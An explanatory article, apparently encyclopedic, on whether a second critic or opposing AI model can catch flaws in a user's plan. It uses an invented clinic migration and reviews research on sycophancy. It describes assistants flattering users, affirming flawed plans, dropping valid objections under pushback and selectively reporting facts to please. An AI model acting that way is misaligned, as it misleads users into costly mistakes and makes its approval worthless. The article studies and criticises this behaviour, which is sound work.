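# One AI assistant or several: whether critic and opposing models can expose flaws in a user's plan

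## What it means to have an AI review a plan

An AI assistant is a computer program that answers requests written in ordinary language. People who bring it a plan, such as a trip, a budget, or a change of software at work, usually want help carrying it out. An assistant reviewing a plan instead looks for reasons it might fail, or might not be worth carrying out, while there is still time to change it. One assistant can do both jobs in the same conversation. A common proposal is to add a second source of judgment, such as another AI model told to find fault, so that flaws come to light before the user acts.

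Wang and Liu (2025), in *Your plan may succeed, but what about failure?*, observed 14 people using OpenAI's ChatGPT to plan something of their own, from losing weight to spending two weeks in Japan, and interviewed them. Participants liked how ChatGPT broke a large goal into small steps but complained that the plans were too ideal for their lives. One participant, travelling to Yellowstone on a flight that landed at 10 pm, said ChatGPT still planned as if for a daytime arrival. Wang and Liu concluded that ChatGPT's encouraging tone sometimes hid signs of possible failure. Because the sample was small and they did not follow the plans into practice, the study shows that this happens but gives little indication of how often.

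### Models, prompts and context

An assistant's answers come from a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to produce text of its own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), by more than 100 independent experts, distinguishes the model from the system around it. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software.

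The prompt is whatever the user submits. The context is all the text the model works from when it answers, usually the prompt, the earlier messages in the conversation, any attached documents and any standing instructions. The context window is the limit on how much text a model can read at once. *A Tutorial on Prompt Engineering* (Loweimi, Daneshvar and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that models also make the best use of the beginning and end of a long text and the worst use of the middle. A date that the user mentions once, halfway through a long planning session, may therefore affect the answer less than it should. If the assistant's memory feature is off, the user can start a new conversation and show the same model the plan without the earlier context.

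An AI agent is a system in which a model uses tools, such as a web browser or file access, to work through a task in many steps with little supervision. An agent could open a contract and look up its end date, whereas a model without tools depends on what the user has typed or attached. Researchers also use "agent" more loosely for each model in a group discussion.

How a model tends to answer depends on its training. Developers first expose it to billions or trillions of examples of text and other material, and it picks up patterns from them. They then refine its behaviour with methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare different answers to the same prompt and mark the ones they prefer. Developers use these ratings to train a second program, the reward model, which predicts how well people would like a given answer. The language model then produces many answers,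 the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes the language model more likely to give the kinds of answers that score highly. The ratings concern how an answer reads, so an agreeable answer can outscore one that brings bad news.

### Who does the reviewing

In the simplest arrangement, one assistant helps write the plan and is also its only reviewer. A critic model is a model, or a separate run of the assistant's own model, whose only task is to find faults in something already written. A devil's advocate is a person or model told to argue against the plan, whatever their own assessment. In a debate, two models argue opposite sides before a judge, who is normally the user when the plan is the user's own. Researchers compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues one side without an opponent. A panel collects responses to the plan from several agents, often in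 different roles such as finance and staffing.

### A clinic changes its appointment system

In this invented example, a clinic plans to replace its appointment system over one weekend. The contract for the old system ends on Friday evening, and the clinic cannot go back to it after that. On Saturday, staff set up the new system. On Sunday, they have to import 60,000 records before the supplier closes the import service at midnight. The new system can import 2,000 records an hour. The records come in an export file from the old system, and nobody has checked whether the file includes patients' appointment reminders. Reception staff are trained on Monday, after the clinic has opened. The clinic pays overtime for this work to avoid closing on a weekday.

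A plan like this has a goal, which here is to have the new system working on Monday without losing a working day. It has ordered steps, which use resources: staff, overtime money, hours and the speed of the import. The steps must fit within constraints, at least two of which the clinic cannot change: the end of the contract and the midnight closing of the import service. The plan also depends on assumptions, which must be true for the steps to achieve the goal. People write down most of the other parts, but they often leave their assumptions unwritten or are not aware of making them.

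### Steps, assumptions and goals

A reviewer can ask whether the steps can work. At 2,000 an hour, Sunday's 60,000 records need 30 hours, but the clinic has only 24, so 12,000 records would still be missing at midnight. Monday's steps are in the wrong order, since reception opens before anyone there has learned the system.

Researchers in AI planning have turned this sort of check into a procedure. A prompt in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) has the model take each action in turn, look up the conditions it requires, check that they hold, and work out the resulting state. This procedure should catch the Monday problem in the clinic's plan, because booking a patient requires someone who can use the system, and at opening time there is nobody who can. But it would be harder to run on the clinic's plan, because the prompt comes with a formal definition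 of every action and its conditions, and nobody has written those for a clinic. The reviewer must supply the conditions from general knowledge.

Checking the logic of a plan's steps does not show whether its assumptions are true. The import might run perfectly and still leave the clinic without reminders. In *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), Dewar presents a method for dealing with this problem, which he first developed for military planners. He calls an assumption load-bearing if the plan's success depends heavily on it, and vulnerable if events could well overturn it. The assumptions to look for are those that are both. His example is a dinner for two at a restaurant. The assumption that the other person is free on Friday is always load-bearing, but it is much more vulnerable for a first date than for a spouse's birthday. The planner may also assume, without noticing, that the guest likes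 seafood. Once someone points this out, the planner can easily check by asking when inviting the guest.

By the same test, the assumption that the clinic's export file is complete is load-bearing, and it has to count as vulnerable because nobody has checked the file. Dewar also distinguishes shaping actions, which make an assumption more likely to hold (phoning ahead for a table), from hedging actions, which prepare for its failure (arranging to borrow a neighbour's car in case one's own breaks down). The clinic has done no hedging. It gives up the old system on Friday, before anyone knows whether the new one works, which makes every other mistake in the plan more damaging.

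An outsider may notice assumptions that planners miss because they are too familiar. In its description of the book, RAND, a research organisation, attributes surprises to assumptions that leaders did not anticipate or had forgotten they were making. Dewar reports that after planners list all the load-bearing assumptions they can think of, a fresh observer will often add one that seems obvious. He writes that his method typically turns up at least one or two hidden assumptions that matter. However, Dewar is assessing a method he developed himself, and he grants that the number of surprises it has prevented is difficult to measure directly. His observers were also people, with work experience that the planners did not share.

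AI-written plans have hidden assumptions too. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), participants received such a plan for analysing user reviews and took short quizzes on what each step assumed. One step was to pick out the most common issues, which makes sense only if the issues people mention most often matter most to them. A reader in a hurry would probably miss that assumption.

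A reviewer may also doubt that the plan's goal is wise, but that can be a difference in preference rather than a flaw in the plan. The clinic has decided that staying open on weekdays is worth the overtime. Another clinic might close for a day to save money, and neither would be making an error. A reviewer who lists the overtime as a flaw is substituting its own preference for the clinic's. The distinction is not always so clear. If the clinic had chosen overtime because it miscalculated and thought this was the cheaper option, the reviewer would be right to object, but it would be objecting to an assumption.

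Existing tests of AI planning mostly do not assess whether the goal itself is sound. Under the scoring guide in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026), the judge sees only the goal, the available tools and the written plan, and deducts marks for missing steps, poor ordering and unsupported assumptions. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) sorts errors into six categories, including misunderstanding the user's request and breaking a constraint the user stated. Its judges must keep checking after the first error, and must fail a plan that looks consistent but cannot lead to the right answer. Both grade plans that AI agents produced for a task somebody else had set, so a competent plan for a foolish request could score well on either.

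### Two replies to the same request

Suppose the clinic's manager describes the plan to an assistant and asks for a checklist for the weekend. The two replies below are also invented.

| Day | A compliant reply | A reply that finds the faults |
|---|---|---|
| Friday | Save the export file. Confirm that the old contract has ended. | Before the contract ends, check that the export includes patient reminders. Ask the old supplier for another week of access; at present you have nothing to fall back on. |
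| Saturday | Install the new system. Create staff accounts and test each login. | Install the new system early enough to start the import by 6 pm, if the supplier allows it. |
| Sunday | Start the import just after midnight. Check progress every four hours. Confirm that all 60,000 records have arrived. | The import needs 30 hours and Sunday has 24. On the present schedule 12,000 records will be missing at midnight. |
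| Monday | Open as usual. Hold the staff training session. | Reception will open before anyone has learned the system. Move the training to Saturday, or to early Monday before the doors open. |

The compliant reply does what the manager asked, and most of its lines would belong in any good checklist. But "Confirm that all 60,000 records have arrived" lists as a task something that cannot happen by midnight. Lines like this may come from a tendency that Loweimi and colleagues describe, in which a model fills gaps in a request with plausible defaults instead of stopping. Their tutorial offers practical advice but no measurements of its own, so it doesn't show how common this tendency is.

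The faults in the right-hand column differ in what an assistant needs to catch them. The manager's message contains everything needed to catch the import problem. The reminders are different, because a model that cannot open the export file cannot know what is in it. It can only point out that nobody has checked, while the old supplier can still produce another file. The right-hand reply also does not mention the overtime.

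### Recall and precision

To compare reviewers, researchers need to measure both recall and precision. Recall is the share of a plan's real faults that a reviewer finds, and precision is the share of the reviewer's complaints that are real faults.

The clinic's plan has four faults: the import cannot be finished on Sunday, the training comes too late, nobody has checked the reminders, and the clinic cannot return to the old system after Friday. Suppose a reviewer correctly identifies the first three, but also complains that overtime wastes money and that the new system may not run on the clinic's computers, although it does. The reviewer has found three of the four faults, a recall of 75%, and three of its five complaints were justified, a precision of 60%.

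A reviewer can easily do well on just one of these figures. A reviewer that objects to every line of the plan will probably have high recall, but the manager will have to separate the four real faults from many false alarms. A reviewer that mentions only the import scores 100% on precision and 25% on recall. The compliant checklist has zero recall, and its precision is undefined because it contains no complaints.

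Calculating either figure requires knowing which faults are real. The faults in the clinic's plan are known because they were put there on purpose, but nobody has a full list of the faults in an actual plan, so recall in particular can only be guessed. The count also gives every fault the same weight. A reviewer that catches the late training but misses the lack of any way to return to the old system gets the same score as one that does the reverse, though the clinic could probably cope with untrained staff for a Monday morning more easily than with no appointment system for a week.

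## Unquestioned compliance with a user's plan

An assistant complies without question when it helps carry out or polish a plan without raising a flaw it could have found. The compliant reply to the clinic's manager did this when it scheduled the import for Sunday and when it did not mention that nobody had checked the export file for reminders.

Researchers have mostly studied a related behaviour, sycophancy, a model's tendency to fit its answer to what the user believes or wants to hear, at the expense of accuracy. Sycophancy can cause unquestioned compliance, but so can inability, since a model that gets the division wrong will also schedule the import. A compliant reply also doesn't have to flatter the user. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, give the example of a user who writes "I think X. What should I do?" A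 model that offers suggestions without questioning X can implicitly affirm the user's view. Many requests for help with a plan take this form.

### Why the flaw goes unmentioned

The assistant may miss the flaw. It copies "60,000 records" and "2,000 an hour" into the checklist but never divides one by the other to see how long the work will take. Telling such an assistant to be more frank will not help, because it hasn't noticed a problem to report. The manager might expose the flaw by asking how long each step takes, attaching the supplier's documents, or switching to a model that checks plans better.

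In other cases, the assistant may be able to find the flaw but not mention it. Perhaps the manager wrote that the whole team is excited and the weekend is settled, and the assistant matches that enthusiasm. Extra checking would add little here. The assistant's reporting has to change, either through training or through a standing instruction to list faults before helping.

Both failures can produce the same checklist. As a rough test, the manager could open a new conversation and ask only how long it takes to import 60,000 records at 2,000 an hour. If the model gets this wrong, it lacked the ability. If it answers 30 hours, it had the ability, but that doesn't prove it did the sum the first time, because noticing that a calculation is needed is harder than doing it when asked.

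An assistant can also raise the flaw and then back down. The manager replies, "We've done bigger moves than this, it'll be fine," and the assistant apologises and puts the import back on Sunday, although the reply does nothing to make the import faster. If the manager had instead written that the supplier had doubled the speed to 4,000 records an hour, the import would take 15 hours and the assistant would be right to withdraw the objection. An assistant should drop an objection when the user supplies a fact or a reason, but not when the user has only repeated the plan or become annoyed.

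### Hard cases

Suppose the manager asks the assistant only to put the schedule into a table. The assistant should make the table, and it can add a line underneath saying that the import needs 30 hours. The line takes a few seconds to read, and without it the clinic could lose 12,000 records. Leaving it out is still unquestioned compliance, because the assistant could have found the problem even though the request was narrow. But a manager who wanted a table does not want a page of remarks about overtime and staffing.

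OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, leaves some room for judgment about whether to criticize a plan unasked. In the passages quoted in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT's 'annoying' new personality* (Nolan, 2025), OpenAI wants the assistant to act as a "firm sounding board" when a user asks for criticism, which the manager has not done. OpenAI also writes that the assistant exists to help users, not to agree with them all the time. A workable rule might be to mention, unasked, only flaws that would defeat the plan or that the user could not undo.

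A user may also know about a risk and accept it. If the clinic has asked the old supplier for another week, found the price too high and decided to go ahead without a way to switch back, an assistant that helps is respecting a decision. But the manager has to know the particular risk. "We know it's tight" would not show that the manager has accepted the risk with the import, because someone who writes that probably believes, wrongly, that the import can finish in time.

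Sometimes the user knows more than the model. A contractor who has moved ten clinics to this system might know that the limit of 2,000 records an hour applies to each connection, and that the clinic will use four. The import would then take seven and a half hours, and the assistant's objection would be mistaken. Since the assistant cannot know this, it does best to ask whether the limit covers the whole import, which the contractor can answer in one line. If the user replies only "I'm experienced at this", the question is still unanswered.

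### How training can reward agreement

Raters judge how an answer reads, so one who compares the two replies to the clinic manager without doing the arithmetic may well prefer the tidy checklist. One such rating does little harm, but if raters consistently favour agreeable answers, even slightly, the reward model learns to score agreement higher. Training then makes the language model more agreeable in general, including when the same raters would have wanted an objection if they had known about the flaw.

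This concern predates the current models. The Atlantic cites a 2023 paper in which researchers from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, called sycophancy a "general behavior of state-of-the-art AI assistants". People tend to like agreeable answers, so a developer that trains models on their approval has to find another way to keep the models from agreeing too readily.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

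OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a case in which the company's checks failed. OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the updated model was too agreeable. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

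The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably added to the problem because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It also noted that the assistant's memory of a user can worsen sycophancy in some cases, though it had no evidence that memory does so broadly. In an earlier, shorter post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

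OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not report an experiment that removed one change at a time. Its account therefore supports the idea that user approval can push a model towards agreement, but does not show how much of that effect came from the buttons.

The failure of the tests is just as relevant to plans. OpenAI's automated tests had good results, and so did its A/B tests, in which a small share of users tried the new version and the company compared their reactions with those of other users. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no test before launch measured sycophancy specifically, and OpenAI released the update because of the positive results. An A/B test that relies on users' approval has the same weakness as the rating of a single reply, since people judge before anything has gone wrong. Kelsey Piper, a journalist whom Nolan quotes,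 guessed that the tests might also have misled OpenAI because a flattering answer probably wins a side-by-side comparison, even though flattery in every answer puts people off.

One of the best-known stories from that week did involve a plan. The technology news site VentureBeat reported that a Reddit user had described a joke business to ChatGPT, selling excrement on a stick, and that ChatGPT had called the idea genius and suggested putting $30,000 into it. The Atlantic repeated the praise but wrote that ChatGPT "reportedly" gave it. The story comes from one user's post, so it is evidence that such a reply could occur, but not of how often. Later in the year, a post with the opposite outcome spread just as widely. According to Tangermann's *What Happens If You Tell ChatGPT You’re Quitting Your Job*, a user announced that they were leaving their job for a terrible business idea, and ChatGPT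 did not encourage them.

### How often assistants endorse what users do

Most measurements of sycophancy concern opinions, facts or personal conduct, not plans. *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) lists existing benchmarks for mathematics, medicine, finance, conversation, assistants with memory, and tasks that combine text with other media, but none for planning.

The closest large study is about conduct. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science* version), Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models a total of 11,587 queries. Of these, 3,027 were general requests for advice. Another 2,000 came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, and the researchers used only posts where the forum had judged that the poster was. The remaining 6,560 were statements about potentially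 harmful acts, such as lying about having sent documents or pasting a supervisor's signature onto work. A language model sorted the replies by whether they explicitly affirmed the user's action.

Cheng and colleagues report that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, on average. For the general requests, people affirmed the user's actions 39% of the time, and the models' reported rate was 48% higher. This appears to mean 48 percentage points, which would put the models at about 87%, because the researchers label each model's result with its difference from the human rate. The models also affirmed 51% of the Reddit users whom the forum had judged to be in the wrong, and 47% of the harmful acts.

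The human rate for the Reddit posts is 0% because of how the researchers chose the posts, so any model that sometimes disagrees with the forum, for any reason, will look more affirming than people. The comparison on general requests avoids this problem, but its rate leaves out replies with no explicit verdict. For a typical model, only 885 of the 3,027 general requests produced a reply that counted. The clinic's compliant checklist contains no verdict on the plan, so it could easily have been excluded. Cheng and colleagues say in their preprint that the results hold when they also count implicit affirmation, which makes the finding somewhat more relevant to checklists.

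Whether someone behaved badly in a quarrel is a matter of judgement, and Reddit votes are one way to judge it, but some flaws in a plan can be found by arithmetic. For example, processing 60,000 records at 2,000 an hour takes 30 hours, so the work will not fit into a day. Models may be less inclined to go along with an error that they can calculate, but these figures cannot settle whether they are.

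Cheng and colleagues then tested how agreement affects people in three experiments with 2,405 participants. In one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight turns with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those who had talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the two experiments where participants imagined themselves in somebody else's conflict. Neither outcome changed significantly with whether the reply was warm or neutral in style, or with whether participants thought a person had written it. So giving the clinic's manager the same checklist in a cooler tone would probably not make the manager more doubtful of it.

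Rates of sycophancy can be far higher among people who have already come to harm. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied the conversations of 19 users who reported psychological harm from chatbots, and found markers of sycophancy in more than 80% of the chatbots' messages. They chose these users because of that harm, and the conversations were mostly about beliefs and relationships, so the figure does not describe ordinary use.

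### What agreement costs a novice

In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) tested whether a chatbot's agreement makes people worse at a task. They asked 24 undergraduates to repair two small machine-learning programs, each with four planted errors. Every participant worked on one program with a sycophantic chatbot and the other with a less sycophantic one, with 10 to 15 minutes for each.

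The set-up closely matches an assistant that has information about a flaw in a user's plan but leaves it out. Before each reply, a separate model compared the participant's message with the solutions and identified which of the participant's beliefs were wrong. Both chatbots received this information, but only the sycophantic one had instructions to agree with the user anyway. The two scored 82% and 80% on a general test of college computer science, so the instruction had not made the sycophantic chatbot less capable.

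Bo and colleagues measured how much each program improved on a scale from 0% (the faulty program) to 100% (all four errors fixed). Participants averaged 49.3% with the less sycophantic chatbot and 4.8% with the sycophantic one. Individual results varied widely, but a gap this large would be unlikely to arise by chance. Participants asked the two chatbots similar numbers of misconceived questions and relied on them about equally, but when they relied on the sycophantic one, they spent much more of the time following bad advice. One participant asked a question based on a mistake, received irrelevant code that seemed to confirm it, and spent several turns trying to get the code to run.

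Seventeen of the 24 participants (71%) described no difference between the chatbots related to agreement, and participants rated the two about equally helpful and reliable. Some who noticed a difference blamed themselves for it. One thought the sycophantic chatbot had offered no alternatives because they themselves had not asked open-ended questions.

This is better evidence about plans than the Reddit posts, because a program, like a schedule, either works or does not. The clinic's manager is probably a novice at moving patient records, too. But the participants were repairing somebody else's code under time pressure and had no plan of their own to defend. The less sycophantic chatbot also had help that an ordinary assistant lacks: another model, which had been given the solutions, had already identified the user's mistakes. The 44.5-point gap therefore shows how much harm withholding an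 available correction can do, but it probably overstates what a user would gain by switching from one commercial assistant to another.

In pilot tests, Bo and colleagues noticed that their two chatbots behaved alike when people asked an open question, such as what was wrong with the code, because the question revealed little of what the person believed. The researchers therefore encouraged participants to start from their own hypotheses. By the same reasoning, a user who asks "What could go wrong on Sunday?" gives an assistant less to agree with than one who says "I think Sunday is long enough for the import, can you write it up?" Asking open questions is only a partial remedy, since a written plan already reveals most of what its author believes.

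In the interviews, twelve participants said that chatbots they used in everyday life gave inconsistent answers in order to keep agreeing with them. Some had started asking "Are you sure?", but several found this futile. If a chatbot changes its answer whenever someone doubts it, the user can't tell from the change whether the first answer was wrong. These are students' recollections, so they don't show how often chatbots back down. A correction can also fail when the chatbot stands by it. One participant believed that their machine-learning model was not overfitting (learning its training examples too closely). When the less sycophantic chatbot told them otherwise, they ignored it and later rated it unreliable.

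### Praise, and tests of newer models

An assistant can praise a plan and still find its faults, or help with a bad plan without a word of praise. Vennemeyer and colleagues therefore measure praise separately from agreement. They count as excessive whatever praise goes beyond what the user's contribution deserves:

excess praise = max(0, praise given − praise warranted)

The more a contribution exceeds what one would expect from the user, the more praise it warrants, but the amount levels off, so even excellent work does not justify unlimited praise. For example, a "Great job" is warranted when a five-year-old solves a simple sum, but not when an engineer does. Two of the researchers labelled 1,000 replies by hand, and the team fitted the formula to part of this set and tested it on separate data.

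By this measure, Vennemeyer and colleagues found excessive praise in 15.1% of replies from OpenAI's GPT-5.4, 12.0% from Claude Sonnet 4.6, 29.0% from Qwen3 30B and 32.3% from DeepSeek V4 Flash. The rates varied widely by subject. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overpraised in 41.9% of replies about moral reasoning, but in only 1.3% about economics and 0.3% about chemistry. GPT-5.4 overpraised in 53.9% of replies about moral reasoning.

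These results do not show that agreement follows the same pattern. If it does, an assistant would be more likely to object to the clinic's arithmetic than to a doubtful judgement, such as giving up the old system on Friday. That would be awkward for planners, because having no way to return to the old system is arguably the more serious fault, and no calculation would reveal it.

In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models, including models from late 2026, on 969 opening messages based on real conversations with ChatGPT. They checked the replies for nine kinds of unwanted social behaviour. Grok 4.7 failed 13.8% of the checks, GPT-6 Astra 19.2% and Claude Opus 5.5 28.6%. Only two of the nine behaviours, deferring to users who are wrong and praising them unprompted, relate to sycophancy, so these figures are not sycophancy rates. The other seven include failing to disclose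 that the user is talking to an AI.

Across all 26 models, unprompted praise occurred in 54% of the checks for it. Huang and colleagues checked for it only on messages that had already drawn it from at least one older model, so the rate in everyday use should be lower. They also favoured small talk when choosing messages and filtered out most requests for help with a problem, which is where plans would appear.

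Huang and colleagues also found that letting Claude Opus 4.6 reason for longer hardly changed its overall failure rate, which was 30.8% with no extra reasoning and 30.9% with the most. More reasoning may well help a model find a scheduling error, but this result suggests it will not cure a habit of pleasing people. The researchers also tested 16 of the models on 229 longer conversations, which are relevant here because planning a move like the clinic's usually takes many messages. In these conversations, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 praised users far more often than in their opening replies. However, the researchers picked conversations in which ChatGPT's first reply was clean and a later one was not, so the results cannot show how often an assistant becomes more flattering as a conversation goes on.

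## The argument that one assistant lacks independent scrutiny

If the clinic's assistant keeps agreeing with the manager, the manager could bring in a second reviewer. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. An assistant that helped build a plan takes over the user's framing of it, and its training has rewarded it for winning approval.
2. Its approval is therefore weak evidence that the plan is sound.
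3. A separate reviewer can find faults that the assistant misses.
4. The user will hear the criticism and use it well.

The conclusion that adding the reviewer improves plans depends on all four premises. If the fourth is false, for example, the clinic might still start the import on Sunday even after the reviewer points out that it takes 30 hours.

### Advocates of an AI that objects

Sarkar (2024), a researcher at Microsoft, argues in *AI Should Challenge, Not Obey* that designers have pictured AI as an assistant that advances a task in whatever direction the user has set. Sarkar proposes another role, the provocateur, which criticises the report or code instead of writing it. It asks where the arguments are weak, what the user has assumed, and whether the work is worth doing. Most tests of AI planning leave out this last question because they take the goal as given.

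Sarkar draws much of his evidence from education. He cites work in which software periodically asked students critical questions about a text, which produced a lasting improvement in their reading comprehension. He grants that such results may not apply to professional work, that constant criticism would frustrate users, and that researchers still lacked benchmark tasks for evaluating a provocateur.

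In *Antagonistic AI*, Cai, Arawjo and Glassman (2024) go further and defend systems that are disagreeable, confrontational or even rude. They distinguish adversarial antagonism, where the system plays against the user as in a game, from argumentative antagonism, which opposes the user's ideas, and personal antagonism, which attacks the user's behaviour, appearance or character. Reviewing a plan calls only for the argumentative kind. The manager needs to hear that the import takes 30 hours, without being insulted for missing it. Cai and colleagues also require that users agree in advance, can stop at any time and understand what the hostility is for, and that the system suit their state of mind and situation.

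Cai and two colleagues instructed ordinary language models to be antagonistic. One of these, which they called Debbie Downer, harshly criticised every idea it received, and one of the researchers found it so useful for brainstorming that they kept using it. The team also ran a two-hour workshop in which 17 people designed imaginary antagonistic systems. The researchers say they did not set out to test whether antagonism works.

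Neither proposal strictly requires a second model. Anyone could give the Debbie Downer instruction to the assistant they already use, and a single assistant could act as a provocateur for ten minutes and then go back to helping. Sarkar and Cai therefore make a case for criticism, but not necessarily for a separate reviewer.

### Whether the assistant takes over the user's view

The first premise has some support. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) describes a test in which models did exercises after the user suggested a wrong answer. Every configuration lost accuracy. In one version, the suggestion came with a plausible but mistaken justification written earlier by another model, and some of the best performers, including DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 Plus, became highly vulnerable to the suggestion. A long planning conversation also accumulates plausible reasoning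 written by a model, but the assistant wrote that reasoning itself.

The chat logs of 19 users harmed by chatbots show how an assistant can adopt a user's framing. Moore and colleagues found that about 36% of the chatbots' messages included a summary of what the user had said. The chatbots often rephrased the user's idea, extended it, and then told the user that it was unique and had grand implications. These cases were extreme, but an assistant could treat a business plan similarly without anyone becoming deluded.

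The second half of the premise, that assistants agree because training rewarded approval, is harder to establish. *Position* (2026), a paper urging developers to optimise models for users' well-being, argues that ratings that favour affirmation train a model to endorse people's beliefs as if that were the same as supporting them. If so, one might expect a model to agree less when the user cannot see its answer.

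In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested four models from OpenAI and Anthropic. They took multiple-choice questions that a model had answered correctly and added a claim that a wrong answer was right. They told the model either that the user would see its reply or that only a private grader would. The models accepted the user's claim about equally often in both cases, although a separate check showed that they could identify who would see the reply. They accepted claims more often from an expert, a textbook or a lookup tool than from the user.

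Shapira and colleagues conclude that models revise their answers in response to whatever is in the context, and give too much weight to a user's unsupported claims. Training on approval could still be the origin, since a habit learned from ratings could persist when no one is rating the answers. The finding matters for the proposal because a second reviewer that reads "Sunday is long enough for the import" may also give the claim too much weight, even though it never helped with the plan and has no user to please.

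Researchers could test the premise on plans with known flaws by asking the same model to review each one twice, once at the end of the conversation that produced it and once in a new conversation. If the model found as many flaws both times, helping to build the plan would not have made it a worse reviewer.

### What an approval is worth

Bayes' rule gives the chance that a plan is sound once the assistant has approved it:

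P(sound | approved) = P(approved | sound) × P(sound) / P(approved)

Suppose the manager puts the chance that the plan is sound at 50%, and the assistant approves 95% of sound plans and 80% of flawed ones (these figures are invented). Out of 100 sound plans and 100 flawed ones, the assistant would approve 95 and 80, so 95 of its 175 approvals would go to sound plans. Its approval would therefore raise the manager's estimate only from 50% to about 54%. If the assistant approved only 30% of flawed plans, 95 of its 125 approvals would go to sound ones, and its approval would raise the estimate to 76%.

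| Assistant (invented figures) | Approves sound plans | Approves flawed plans | Chance the plan is sound after approval | Chance the plan is sound after an objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeable | 95% | 80% | 54% | 20% |
| Discerning | 95% | 30% | 76% | 7% |
| Overcritical | 50% | 30% | 63% | 42% |

The last column shows that an objection from the agreeable assistant is far more informative than its approval. It objects to only 25 of the 200 plans, and 20 of those are flawed. A user who has learned to ignore a flattering assistant should still take its rare objections seriously.

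The second premise is most open to attack because the calculation treats a reply as a bare yes or no, while assistants usually give reasons. If the assistant approves the weekend schedule and writes out that 60,000 divided by 2,000 is 30, the manager can check the arithmetic and compare the result with the hours available, even if the assistant often approves bad plans. But reasons for approving a plan rarely mention what the assistant failed to consider, such as the reminders missing from the export file.

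Filling in the table for real plans requires measuring how often an assistant approves sound plans and how often it approves flawed ones. The Reddit posts in the study by Cheng and colleagues can give only the second rate, because the forum had blamed every poster. A better test would mix sound and flawed plans and count the approvals for each.

### Delusional spiralling

In a long conversation, an assistant may approve a plan many times. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models how repeated agreement affects someone who reasons perfectly. The paper uses "delusional spiralling" to mean that a user becomes dangerously confident in an outlandish belief after long chatbot conversations. The researchers, from MIT and the University of Washington, relied on simulations and did not prove a general theorem.

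The model concerns a single claim that is either true or false. Suppose the claim is that the clinic can finish its move in one weekend, which is false, and that the manager initially gives it a 50% chance of being true. In each round, the manager states a view, choosing it at random in proportion to their current belief. The chatbot then privately draws two facts, each with a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth and a 40% chance of pointing away from it. It reports one of them to the manager, who updates their belief by Bayes' rule.

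An impartial chatbot picks one of its two facts at random and reports it honestly. A sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the view the manager has just stated, even if it has to invent a fact. In the model, the chatbot can be sycophantic in any share of the rounds, from none to all. At first, the manager assumes that the chatbot is always impartial.

Under that assumption, each reported fact multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, so twelve more facts on one side than the other are enough to move the manager from 50% confidence to over 99%. Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations at each level of sycophancy and counted a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if the user reached 99% confidence in the false claim within 100 rounds.

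Catastrophic spirals were very rare with an impartial chatbot. They became significantly more common when the chatbot was sycophantic in 10% of rounds, and when it was sycophantic in every round, half of all conversations ended in a catastrophic spiral. A chatbot that invented facts at random caused fewer spirals than one that invented them to please the user, so the chatbot's agreement caused harm in addition to the harm from false information.

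Forcing the chatbot to tell the truth reduced the problem but did not remove it. Each fact has a 40% chance of supporting the false claim, so if the chatbot can choose between two facts, the chance that at least one supports it is 1 − 0.6², or 64%. When the manager states the false view, a truthful but always sycophantic chatbot can therefore support it 64% of the time, compared with 40% for an impartial one. These figures also imply that once the manager's belief in the false claim passes about 71%, the sycophantic chatbot's next fact is more likely to support the claim than to undermine it.

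Warning the user also helped only partly. Chandra and colleagues gave a second simulated user full knowledge of how a sycophantic chatbot chooses what to say, but not how often it would be sycophantic. This user had far fewer catastrophic spirals, but still significantly more than with an impartial chatbot when 10% to 50% of rounds were sycophantic. At higher rates of sycophancy, the user noticed the pattern and stopped trusting the chatbot. For a warned user, a truthful sycophantic chatbot was more dangerous than one that invented facts, probably because selective truths are harder to recognise as flattery.

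The simulated user gets information only from the chatbot, whereas the clinic's manager can phone the supplier or check the arithmetic. The model therefore shows that agreement can mislead even a careful reasoner, but not how often it misleads real planners. The model also doesn't include a second reviewer. An impartial one would presumably slow the spiral, because the facts it reported would not depend on what the user had just said.

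There is also some evidence from people. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), by Batista and Griffiths, combines a theoretical analysis with an experiment in which information selected to fit people's hypotheses made them more confident in those hypotheses without bringing them closer to the truth.

### Whether a separate reviewer would help

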